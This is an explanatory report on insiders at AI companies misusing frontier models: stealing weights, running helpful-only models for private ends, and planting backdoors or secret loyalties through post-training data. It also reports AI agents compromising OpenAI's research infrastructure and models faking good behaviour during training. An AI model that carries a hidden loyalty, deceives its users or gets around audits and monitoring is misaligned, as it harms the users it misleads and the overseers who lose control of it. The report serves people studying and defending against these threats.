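# Insider misuse of frontier AI models inside the companies that build them

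## What is insider misuse of a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Few companies build such models, and their employees, contractors and executives can use them before anyone outside the company. These people are insiders because they have authorised access to the company's systems. Insider misuse happens when an insider uses or alters the company's model for ends that the company has not legitimately approved, or when a leader of the company directs its models to illegitimate ends. For example, an engineer commits insider misuse by using an unreleased model to attack a former employer's network. A chief executive also commits it if he has the company's chatbot trained to protect his own position and hides this from its users.

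### From training to release

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of data, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, the company uses smaller, mostly private sets of examples to train the model to follow instructions, write software and refuse requests the company considers dangerous. The company can also steer a finished model without changing its weights, through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message.

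Companies deploy a model internally before they release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. At this stage the model already does work such as writing code or analysing data, but only for the company (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that also includes models already on sale, when staff run them with stronger capabilities, broader access or fewer safety filters than customers get. The broader definition is more useful for insider misuse, because a company with no unreleased models may still have an unrestricted copy of one it sells.

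The head start that employees have over the public varies a good deal. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it to the public. For GPT-5, the only public figure is that outside testers had it for three weeks, and internal use may have lasted longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April and then gave it only to selected partners.

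Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a company has to run a model to find out what it can do. The rest has commercial reasons. Stix and colleagues argue that a very capable model is most valuable when it does the work of AI researchers, the scarcest labour an AI company has. They add that a company that sells such a model gives its competitors the same advantage. They infer that Safe Superintelligence, whose one planned product is a superhuman AI, will probably keep every earlier model to itself.

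### What insiders have that customers lack

Insiders may have access to more than an early version of a stronger model. Companies also keep helpful-only models, which are trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. These have legitimate uses. For example, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model could help people with virology, because refusals would have obscured the result. But refusals are a large part of what keeps customers from getting dangerous answers, and someone with access to a helpful-only model doesn't face them.

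Insiders also use a large amount of computing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Most of this goes on agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Together, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the heaviest users were using as much as $23,000 a day. Use climbed steeply in late July, which the developer Simon Willison (2026) guesses is when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Staff outside research are heavy users too. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the average lawyer or recruiter at the company now produces most of their AI output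 with Codex, its coding agent.

Permissions matter as much as quantity. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers, but Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that may read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. They also note that some staff can rewrite system prompts and behavioural guidelines. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee free to set the system prompt could instruct the model always to act in that employee's interest. Staff who prepare post-training data have deeper influence, because training on that data changes the model's weights.

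It is hard to establish how common such permissions are. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence about which tools and permissions internal systems had, and they called their account of internal safeguards speculative. The figures on spending and the documents on helpful-only models have since provided some information. A year later, Delaney and colleagues were still urging companies to tell regulators confidentially how many people hold each kind of access.

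### Access and application

Stix and colleagues distinguish two things that the word "access" often covers. *Privileged access* is an internal group's ability and permission to use a system before outsiders can. The group may be the whole company, a few teams, or a handful of people such as the leadership. *Privileged application* is what the group then does with the system, which ranges from asking it questions, to giving it part of a job, to having it work as a virtual employee with its own project or replace a team.

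A company can use a list of accounts to see who has access to a model, but not what they use it for. An engineer can use the same account to fix a training bug and pursue a private project in the same afternoon. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number of colleagues who might notice misuse. Stix and colleagues expect little meaningful oversight where only the leadership has access.

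### One engineer, three acts

An engineer who prepares post-training data might have an account on the newest internal model, permission to run its helpful-only version for safety tests, and the right to propose changes to the training data. This access would be normal for her job.

Suppose she copies the weights and takes them to a competitor. Theft is the insider threat that security specialists know best, and it is the main subject of a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, on securing model weights. The company loses all control of the model, since the new holder can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere. But the defender has an advantage, because a very large file has to leave a guarded place. The company can restrict who reads the file, limit how much data flows out, and require a second person to approve any export.

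Now suppose she leaves the weights alone and uses the model for her own purposes. She has the helpful-only version search a rival firm's software for exploitable flaws, and keeps the results. Only a page or two of text has left the company, and she was authorized to log in. The company might catch her if it records what staff ask the model and has a person or program check the record for odd patterns. Her spending alone would be unlikely to expose her, because a few hundred dollars of private use is hard to notice when a colleague uses $7,000 of AI on an ordinary day.

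An insider can also alter the model so that it serves someone else. She might add examples to the post-training data that teach it to favour a particular company when it gives advice, or to behave differently when it meets a particular phrase (a backdoor). In the most ambitious version, she instils a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency to advance one actor's interests. She doesn't need to steal the weights, because the company itself delivers the altered model to its customers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that insiders are well placed to do this because most post-training data is private, so outsiders can seldom reach it, and because insiders can study the filters meant to catch bad examples. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than the public data used in pre-training.

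Set against the three acts, the defences that Delaney and colleagues and Banerjee and Aarne discuss have very different reach:

| Defence | Copying the weights | Directing the model to a private end | Altering the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can read or move the weights | Main defence | Almost no effect | Slight: fewer people can swap in another file |
| Logs of staff use, with checks for odd patterns | Slight | Main defence | Slight, unless she uses the model to prepare the data |
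| Refusals that hold even for staff | Almost no effect | Useful, but missing from helpful-only versions | Slight |
| Approval by a second person | Useful for exports | Impractical for every request | Strong, if the reviewer understands the change |
| Signed records of data and weights | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Exposes a swapped file, but not bad data that passed review |
| Tests of the finished model | No effect | No effect | May expose the change, though hidden triggers are hard to find |

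Information security already has terms for some kinds of insider misuse. Theft is a failure of *confidentiality*, which means keeping information secret, and tampering is a failure of *integrity*, which means ensuring that nobody changes a system without authority. Banerjee points out in a separate essay that a company could protect its weights perfectly from theft and still not know whether someone had tampered with the model or its training data. He recommends signed records of how the company trained a model and on what data, with regular checks that the model in service matches them. Such records would expose an engineer who replaced the approved weights with her own. They would help less against an engineer who compromised the model with training examples submitted through the normal process, because the records would still be accurate.

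The private project fits neither term well. The model is still secret and nobody has changed it, but an insider is using it for unauthorized work. Locking the model away would not prevent this, because staff need to use it every day to do their jobs.

The harm added by the private project depends on how much more the internal model can help than models anyone can buy. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies measure this difference directly, by testing whether the internal model helps an expert towards, say, a cyberattack more than public models do. If it does not, the engineer has broken the rules but gained little that she could not have got from a public model. The tests would also have to cover the helpful-only version, since a model that is no more capable than the public one can still comply with many more harmful requests.

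Most of the cases that newspapers report concern secrets. For example, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) describes an alleged bugging at OpenAI. These cases are a poor guide to the other two acts, which do not involve taking secrets.

### Customers, and AI systems that act as insiders

Customers can misuse a model for many of the same ends as insiders, from fraud to hacking, but a company has to defend against the two groups differently. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (Shlegeris, 2025) uses Facebook as an example. Facebook's software applies fixed, automatic limits to every user, so nothing a user types into the box for a new post should ever show them a stranger's private messages. Facebook's engineers need far broader access to do their work, so the company relies on staff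 to check each other. A colleague reviews new code, and several engineers sign off on sensitive commands. There are also fewer insiders than users, and repeated attempts are riskier for insiders because they can be fired or arrested if they are caught testing the limits. An outsider with stolen staff credentials falls between the two groups, because they have an insider's access.

Recent papers also apply the word "insider" to AI systems. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access, and notes that "entity" would work just as well as "person". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from American government definitions, which it reduces to authorised access and a harmful act, intended or not. An AI agent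 with broad permissions can meet both conditions. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

In this report, "insider" refers only to humans and "misuse" only to deliberate acts. This excludes an employee whose badly written prompt sends an agent off course, and a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Delaney and colleagues treat people and misaligned AI separately because the evidence about them differs. To judge whether a model is inclined to do harm, a company can place it in staged situations where it appears to be unobserved, or examine its internal workings. To judge staff, it can use background checks and records of past security violations. The defences overlap more than the evidence does, since logs and limits on permissions help against both.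 However, making a model do exactly what its user asks helps against misaligned AI but also makes the model more useful to a dishonest insider.

The boundary between misuse and misalignment is least clear when an insider has altered a model. A model with a secret loyalty may deceive its users and work towards a hidden goal, as a misaligned model might, but a person chose that goal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the beneficiary of such a loyalty the principal, and gives an AI company executive as one example.

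### The employee who breaks the rules and the executive who sets them

The company's own rules usually settle what counts as misuse by the engineer, who had permission to run safety tests and did something else. A chief executive who wants the same work done can call it a project, assign staff to it and approve the budget. He doesn't need to slip examples past a reviewer if he can tell the post-training team what to train for, and the second person whose approval protects the company against the engineer may well report to him. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior staff have different advantages, since they handle the data and weights directly and their actions attract less notice than an executive's.

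Company authorisation is therefore not enough to rule out misuse. Some purposes, such as breaking the law or deceiving the board, are misuse on any reading. Others are harder to judge, because companies routinely make choices that favour their owners. Banerjee and Aarne compare instilling loyalty in a model with editorial policy at a news network, where the line between standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred. Concealment is probably the best practical sign of misuse. If an executive announces that the company's chatbot will take a political side, customers can reject it. They lose that option if the executive has the same slant trained in and denies it.

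Controls that exempt executives miss the people best able to misuse a model at scale. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that AI companies adopt "zero-trust" rules for the training pipeline, with no exemptions for rank, and explicitly applies them to executives.

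## What was said about insiders before 2025?

The fear that the people building a powerful AI might use it to impose their own will is more than twenty years old. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed it at length in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), while asking what goal programmers should give a superhuman AI. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and wrote partly about the temptations he and his colleagues would face if they built such an AI.

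### Programmers with no special vote

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. He meant this as a starting point, which humanity could use to choose a better arrangement. One of his reasons was to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind". He writes that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else.

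Yudkowsky invents a man called Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world outright. Yudkowsky replies that he would delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it. Dennis could then only recommend a general policy on people who claim the world, and nobody in his position would want a programmer to give the world to some other claimant.

The essay's strictest rule is that once the system is running, programmers have a duty not to tinker with it, because tinkering "constitutes taking over the world". They may still shut it down, refuse to take part, or appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. But they may not adjust the outcome, even for good reasons. When a reader worried that the majority's wishes might override individual rights, Yudkowsky answered that writing in a bill of rights himself would also be a takeover, and that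 he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

He also measures the programmers' influence in bits. If their first design fails, they may try up to two more. Choosing one of three designs gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-two logarithm of three). Choosing one of sixteen would give them four bits, which he strongly advises against. He calls it gerrymandering when programmers search through workable designs for the one that suits them.

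An engineer who secretly changes a finished model to favour one person is acting much like Yudkowsky's tinkering programmer. But Yudkowsky's rules depend on the programmer's own conscience. The programmers control the off switch and choose the judge, and he describes this as a matter of professional ethics. He offers no way for colleagues to catch a Dennis on the team. When he asks whether cautious AI projects would have anything to fight over, he first assumes that the projects run by Dennises are no longer involved.

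He also ranked deliberate villains low among his worries. When people asked, as they sometimes did, what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI, he replied that he would worry about terrorists once he was through worrying about well-intentioned researchers with venture capital. He argued that builders who cannot give an AI a stable goal will cause a catastrophe whatever their intentions, and that university and company researchers were far more likely to build such an AI first. This is a good argument about an AI that nobody can steer, but it is weaker for today's models, which follow instructions well enough that a user's intentions matter a great deal.

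### Disloyal staff as a management problem

Ten years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included disloyal employees in his account of AI risk in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). He divides the task of controlling an AI project in two. The sponsor has to ensure that the project's scientists and programmers act in the sponsor's interest, and the project has to ensure that the AI does not harm the project's interests. Bostrom notes that "standard management techniques apply" to the staff, but that the project will need new techniques for the AI. He calls the second task the control problem.

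The management techniques Bostrom has in mind are careful background checks on key people, a good version-control system (software that records every change to the code) and close oversight by several independent monitors and auditors. He expects them to reduce the risk that an employee will "sabotage or subvert the project", a phrase broad enough to cover altering a model as well as stealing it. He also says they slow the work down, because they require more staff, make hiring harder and discourage independent thought. A project on a tight budget, or in a race that only the winner profits from, may therefore skimp on them, and he thinks the resulting failures could be catastrophic.

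This warning is a few sentences long, and readers could easily come away reassured. IEET, a technology-ethics institute, published a summary of the argument that calls the problem of disloyal engineers "nothing too unusual" before moving on to the control problem.

Bostrom's division also treats the sponsor as the victim, so it covers an engineer who betrays the company but not a chief executive who uses the company's AI against everyone else. He comes closer to that case in an earlier chapter, where he asks how many people's wishes would shape the design of a winning AI. He points out that the people who build a system can be a very different group from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. Its scientists answered to the military, the military to the American government, and the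 government to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. An AI project might need far fewer people, and Bostrom does not rule out a lone hacker. He writes that if one project got far enough ahead to dominate the world, the result could be a democracy or a tyranny.

He then considers what might hold the winners back, and his most interesting answer is their distrust of each other. Suppose a hundred people are in a position to seize power, and sixty of them could do it and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could do the same to the last fifteen. Anyone invited to join the first coup can foresee this, so each of the hundred has a reason to uphold the existing rules.

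Most people are also unwilling to risk everything they have for a chance of more, and many refuse to do certain things whatever the gain. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom notes that using it to conquer the world would have caused almost unthinkable harm. But he expects such restraint to weaken as the technological lead grows. A country that could disarm every other by pressing a button, with nobody hurt, would find a first strike much more tempting.

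Bostrom uses these points mainly to show why an AI would be more dangerous than a group of people. A single AI would have no rival factions, and its parts would be perfectly loyal, so a competitor would find no disgruntled employee to bribe. It could also pursue secret plans more easily than a human organisation. A chief executive with a workforce of obedient AI agents would have some of the same advantages, since he would need fewer human colleagues, who might refuse to help or reveal his plans. Bostrom doesn't develop that case in these passages, although he makes most of the points needed to argue it.

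### The founders of OpenAI on each other

In 2017 the founders of OpenAI had a version of this argument about themselves while deciding who should run the organisation, then a non-profit, and whether to set up a for-profit company. Elon Musk, one of the founders, wanted to be chief executive and would also have been a major shareholder. According to OpenAI, he created a corporation on 15 September to serve as the organisation's new structure.

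Five days later two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected in an email to Musk and Sam Altman, who later became chief executive. They began by calling the negotiation the "highest stakes conversation" they had ever had, according to the copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work.) Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but Sutskever and Brockman answered that his conduct in the negotiation had shown them otherwise. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", in a line that Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the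 future good* uses as its title.

They also had doubts about Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them as saying that they could not fully trust his judgements during the negotiation. They asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk had worried in 2016 about a dictatorship run by Google DeepMind, a rival, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

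These emails call for some caution because the people writing them were bargaining over control of an organisation, and accusing a rival of wanting too much power is to be expected in that situation. The emails came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where each side had reason to select the ones that helped its case. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI says that talks ended when it refused Musk full control, and it accuses him of quoting snippets out of context to suggest that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic". Even so, the emails show that Sutskever and Brockman, who expected to build AGI, thought one of their own colleagues might end up controlling it alone and considered this serious enough to risk the deal.

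The email excerpts these outlets published are about shares and job titles. They don't cover how a chief executive would get an AI to serve him, who would have to help, or how the staff might notice. The emails stayed private until the lawsuit, so outside researchers could not have taken up the question from them.

The public got a much milder version in OpenAI's *Charter* of 2018. In it, OpenAI promises to use any influence it has over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Here the company comes fairly close to naming insiders as a danger, since it admits that the private interests of staff and investors could pull it away from its mission. But the pledge on power includes no test for when a concentration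 of power is undue and names nobody to apply one, so a leader who wanted more control could sincerely say that the amount he was asking for was not undue.

### Security work and the theft of weights

Security specialists gave more practical advice, mostly about theft. In October 2023, OpenAI announced that it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

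The most thorough work of this kind is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 security and other senior staff from frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and used the experts' views to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class.

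The five security levels are based on these scores. Each level describes the protection a company needs against one class of attacker, and includes everything from the levels below it. RAND generally places a defence at the lowest level where the attackers have a realistic chance (a score above 1) of using the method it counters. The researchers adjusted these placements after further rounds with the experts.

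| Level | Attackers a system at this level should stop | Measures that affect staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees get access to the weights, and the company logs it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Logs of all sensitive interactions, regular security training |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, interfaces that resist copying, an insider threat programme |
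| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Occasional integrity tests of employees, vetting of investors and others with influence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone |

RAND's security levels cover insiders only from SL3 up. RAND acknowledges that this leaves a gap, and warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a company that has stopped at SL2. SL3 groups disgruntled employees with criminal hackers and industrial spies because defending against each takes a similar investment, although the measures overlap only partly. No company could reach SL5 when RAND published the report.

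The experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company cut that number drastically, for example to a few dozen at most. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests easing the conflict with restricted interfaces, which let staff work with a model without letting them copy it.

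This is sensible advice for preventing theft, but it does little about an employee's private project, which doesn't require copying the weights. At SL3, RAND also recommends monitoring and blocking suspicious queries, and avoiding ways of using a model that bypass monitoring or constraints. These measures might catch some private projects if a company applied them to all its staff. But RAND lists them as ways to prevent theft of the weights, and a security team following the list would look for attempts at copying.

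RAND's report deliberately covers "exclusively" the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and gives two reasons. First, a thief can cheaply use the results of a very expensive process (training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million). Second, weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the file is so large, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's structure and leave with it. Neither reason applies well to an insider who misuses a model without taking it.

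The RAND report also excludes attacks that alter a model. It omits the poisoning of training data from its list of attacks because poisoning is less likely to form part of a theft. It calls protecting a model's integrity and preventing the misuse of legitimate interfaces important but does not cover them, so its researchers knew about both forms of insider misuse. Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) again addressed a problem of secrecy. It adapts the framework to the unauthorised disclosure of research methods and know-how, with 44 attack methods and five new levels.

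The method does apply to insiders who work for someone else. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the company, all of which are ways for an outside power to get the weights through an employee. The method fits an employee or executive with ambitions of his own less well, although by including investor vetting at SL4, RAND at least recognises that a person can be dangerous because of his influence over the company.

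### The first company safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Such frameworks set out which precautions a company will take as its models become more capable. RAND explains that the companies often defined their security levels by the kinds of attacker a model should be safe from, but had not yet made concrete plans for the security measures. RAND's own five security levels were meant to help companies make those plans.

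RAND's account does not make clear how far these frameworks governed what employees did with a model before its release. RAND lists internal deployment among the five settings in which a company has to protect a model, alongside training, research, public access and copies run by other organisations, but treats it as one more place from which someone might take the weights. Stix and colleagues could still only speculate about any such rules in 2025.

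### Sleeper agents

The technical work closest to the problem of altered models came from Anthropic. In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models that behave well until a particular trigger appears. They found that this kind of backdoor can survive standard safety training.

Some research before 2025 described two threats. One is an AI that learns to fake good behaviour during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. The other is model poisoning, in which people deliberately train a model to look safe but misbehave when it encounters a chosen trigger. The poisoner could be a malicious developer or an outsider who plants examples in the training data.

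The result meant that a company could not assume its ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor that a dishonest engineer had put in earlier. But the researchers built the backdoors themselves, with full control of the training, so their experiments could not show whether an employee would get one past reviewers. The hidden behaviour also did not serve any particular person's interests. Making a model do that reliably, across many situations and without users noticing, is a different and probably harder task.

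### What was still missing at the end of 2024

The worry was old by then, so any delay by AI safety researchers was in turning it into practical work. RAND had done such work for theft, naming the attackers, listing their methods, estimating which would succeed and matching each with a defence. None of these texts does the same for an engineer who uses a model for private ends or changes whom it serves. A worked threat model would start from a particular job and its permissions, follow the engineer step by step, and identify where a colleague or a monitoring system could notice. It would also have to estimate what she gained, because that determines how much a company should spend on stopping her.

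*Sleeper Agents* tested whether hidden behaviour lasts, but researchers had not yet tested whether they could train a model to be broadly loyal to one person, or whether an alignment audit (an examination of a model for hidden goals or behaviour) would detect that loyalty. Real events gave them some reason to investigate. In 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed an intern whom it accused of interfering with the training of its models.

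Countermeasures were weakest against a company's own leaders. The background checks and auditors that Bostrom described protect a sponsor from his employees, and a company's leaders would themselves approve and pay for most of RAND's measures. OpenAI's Charter and Yudkowsky addressed leaders who were themselves the danger, the Charter with a promise and Yudkowsky with an appeal to conscience. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had relied on a more effective check, since Musk needed his fellow founders' agreement to get the control he wanted.

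## Why did the threat draw attention only around 2025?

Between January and April 2025, three research groups published work that treated people inside AI companies as a distinct danger. The earliest was *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. It criticised companies' safety frameworks and outside testers, including METR itself, for concentrating on checking a model before its public release. METR argues that this approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but that a powerful model can harm the public while only its developer has it.

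Thieves might steal the model, it might pursue goals that nobody gave it, or employees might misuse it "for ideological or practical reasons". Testing the model after months of internal use can't undo misuse that has already happened. METR's example is a helpful-only image generator that can produce a realistic photograph of any scene. People who don't know that such a model exists have less reason to be suspicious of pictures, so they are easier to fool. METR recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, monitor that use, publish their rules for it and protect whistleblowers better.

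METR writes only a few sentences about employees misusing models and doesn't describe how they would do it, but it lists such misuse, theft and misaligned AI as equal risks. RAND's report on model weights had excluded employee misuse the year before.

### April 2025

A fictional scenario and two longer reports appeared in April. The scenario, *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, came out shortly before the reports and follows an invented American company that uses its best models internally to speed up its own research. A chief executive doesn't take over in either of its two endings. In one, misaligned AIs escape everyone's control. In the other, the government partly nationalises AI in time, and the chief executive is one of several people on a final oversight committee. The same group, the AI Futures Project, later wrote a scenario in which a chief executive does take over, *How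 an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. There the group describes the committee's extreme power as an undesirable part of the earlier ending. Its members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming that humanity avoids an AI takeover.

*AI 2027* probably helped readers picture a company whose most important AI work happens out of sight. It is unlikely to have prompted the two reports, which came out about two weeks later and must already have been nearly finished.

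One of them was *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford. It describes how a small group, such as the leaders of an AI company, could use AI to seize control of a state. The other was Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which covers internal deployment in general and appeared within days of the first. Apollo's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* calls internal deployment a neglected area. Apollo followed *AI Behind Closed Doors* with a memorandum on European law and an article in *TIME* written with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

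Davidson claims that AI-enabled coups are comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power in pursuit of goals no human gave them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he ranks coups second to AI takeover in importance, but ahead of it once he accounts for how few people work on them. His ranking covers seizures of power by presidents and generals as well as by AI executives. It does not cover an engineer who uses an unreleased model to break into a rival's network, which would do much less harm but is probably more likely.

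### Who took it up

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, quickly responded with a short profile of the problem, *AI-enabled power grabs*. The profile draws largely on the Forethought report and recommends that companies monitor how their own staff use AI and restrict access to helpful-only models. Hadshar then wrote a much fuller profile for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, which places the problem among the most pressing in the world. When she announced it in *New 80k problem profile*, she thought it was one of the few accounts of the overall risk.

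Lamerton's *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* is the best record of how the idea spread from there. Alfie Lamerton had set up a small organisation to study "lock-in", in which a group's hold on power becomes permanent, and he was looking for a technical project. After hearing an interview with Davidson, he proposed applying the methods of *Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 study of hidden triggers, to models with secret loyalties, and planned a six-week pilot. When he visited Forethought, its researchers told him they were looking for someone to do this kind of work and introduced him to Fabien Roger, who joined the project. It led to Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which reports the first test models built to have a secret loyalty.

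By then there was a small literature. In January 2026 Forethought published *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a research note on preventing planted loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, addressed recommendations to the US government. They want teams from the intelligence agencies to test the security of AI companies' infrastructure, and private security firms to try to poison frontier models. They also want federal security guidance and a centre where companies and agencies can share warnings.

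*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* then appeared as a position paper at ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It argues that the field should make research on secret loyalties a priority. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, by the same authors, summarises their proposals, which are to build more test models, try existing defences on them, find out which methods of attack are practical, protect the monitoring systems, and look for ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training.

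### How many people, and how much money

The field is still tiny. 80,000 Hours knew of "a few dozen people" working to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration through AI, fewer of them full-time. In a 2026 LessWrong essay, *Extreme power concentration*, a writer at the research group EuroSafeAI estimated that perhaps a dozen people worked on it full-time. The essay names only Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI itself as organisations with a large part in the work.

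Both estimates are informal guesses by people who want more people to join their field. They are also a poor measure of work on insider misuse, because they include people who study surveillance or the effect of automation on wages and leave out security staff at AI companies who may spend part of their time on insider threats. The number of people working on planted loyalties in particular must be smaller than either estimate.

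Funding came before most of the research. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, offered up to $4 million for work on AI and concentrated power. Its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* lists suggested topics such as publicly run AI, open models and income redistribution, but none concerns what employees do with internal models. The institute made 13 awards, including one to Formation Research for forecasting lock-in, and says one initial aim was to find out who was working on the problem. This is presumably the $4 million programme that 80,000 Hours describes as the only public funding round it knew of as of September 2025.

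A second funding round, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, closed in July 2026. It offered typical grants of between $100,000 and $2 million a year, for six to eighteen months. Two of its twelve priority areas deal directly with people inside AI companies, one on secret loyalties and one on company policies. Longview still says that "not enough people work on it directly".

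Agreement that the problem is serious has grown faster than work on it. According to the LessWrong essay *Extreme power concentration*, speakers at alignment workshops now mention the problem regularly and most people seem to accept that it is serious, but many aren't sure what to do about it.

### Researchers were working on misaligned AI

Davidson told AXRP that a great many safety researchers had worked on accidental misalignment, in which a model acquires bad goals without anyone intending it, but very few had worked on detecting goals that a person had planted and was trying to hide. Even *Sleeper Agents*, which dealt with planted behaviour, was motivated by concern about accidental misalignment.

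The wider literature fits his description. According to Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, 80,000 Hours' 2022 introduction to the dangers of AI gave misaligned power-seeking as the main concern. *Alignment is not all you need* similarly argues that discussions of AI risk centre on malfunctions, misuse and misalignment and often overlook who gains power.

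These sources show where the attention went, and it probably delayed work on insiders, though that is an inference. The usual categories of AI risk may also have contributed. People who study misuse tend to picture a customer or a terrorist, while people who study misalignment picture a model that nobody meant to corrupt. An engineer who secretly trains a model to serve her fits both categories, so each group of researchers could leave the problem to the other. Richard Ngo, in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposes replacing these categories with "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to gain power illegitimately. An executive and a model loyal to him would be one such coalition.

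Davidson and 80,000 Hours describe the field as a whole and don't discuss how safety teams inside the companies chose their priorities. Neither makes the stronger charge that these teams overlooked their own colleagues as a possible threat, and any claim about the teams is conjecture.

People also had a respectable reason to put misalignment first. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that if nobody can control an AI, it matters little who gives it orders. Discussions of insiders often begin by assuming that AI can be controlled. In Davidson's interview with 80,000 Hours, the host asks listeners to imagine that the models reliably do what their operators want. Davidson thinks the danger exists even without that assumption, because a leader who wrongly believes his AI is loyal can still use it to seize power, then lose that power to the AI.

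But this reason had weakened by 2023, when millions of people were using chatbots that mostly followed instructions. If it were the only reason, interest in insider misuse should have grown about two years earlier.

### Security meant keeping the weights in

Security specialists had a similar gap. Davidson told AXRP that they concentrate on stopping people from copying the weights, whereas a secret loyalty requires permission to change them. He would like companies to identify the measures that best prevent unauthorised changes and give them higher priority. Banerjee and Aarne also see an imbalance. Secrecy gets some attention through work such as RAND's, and market pressure keeps systems running because customers notice outages, but few customers could tell if someone had tampered with a model.

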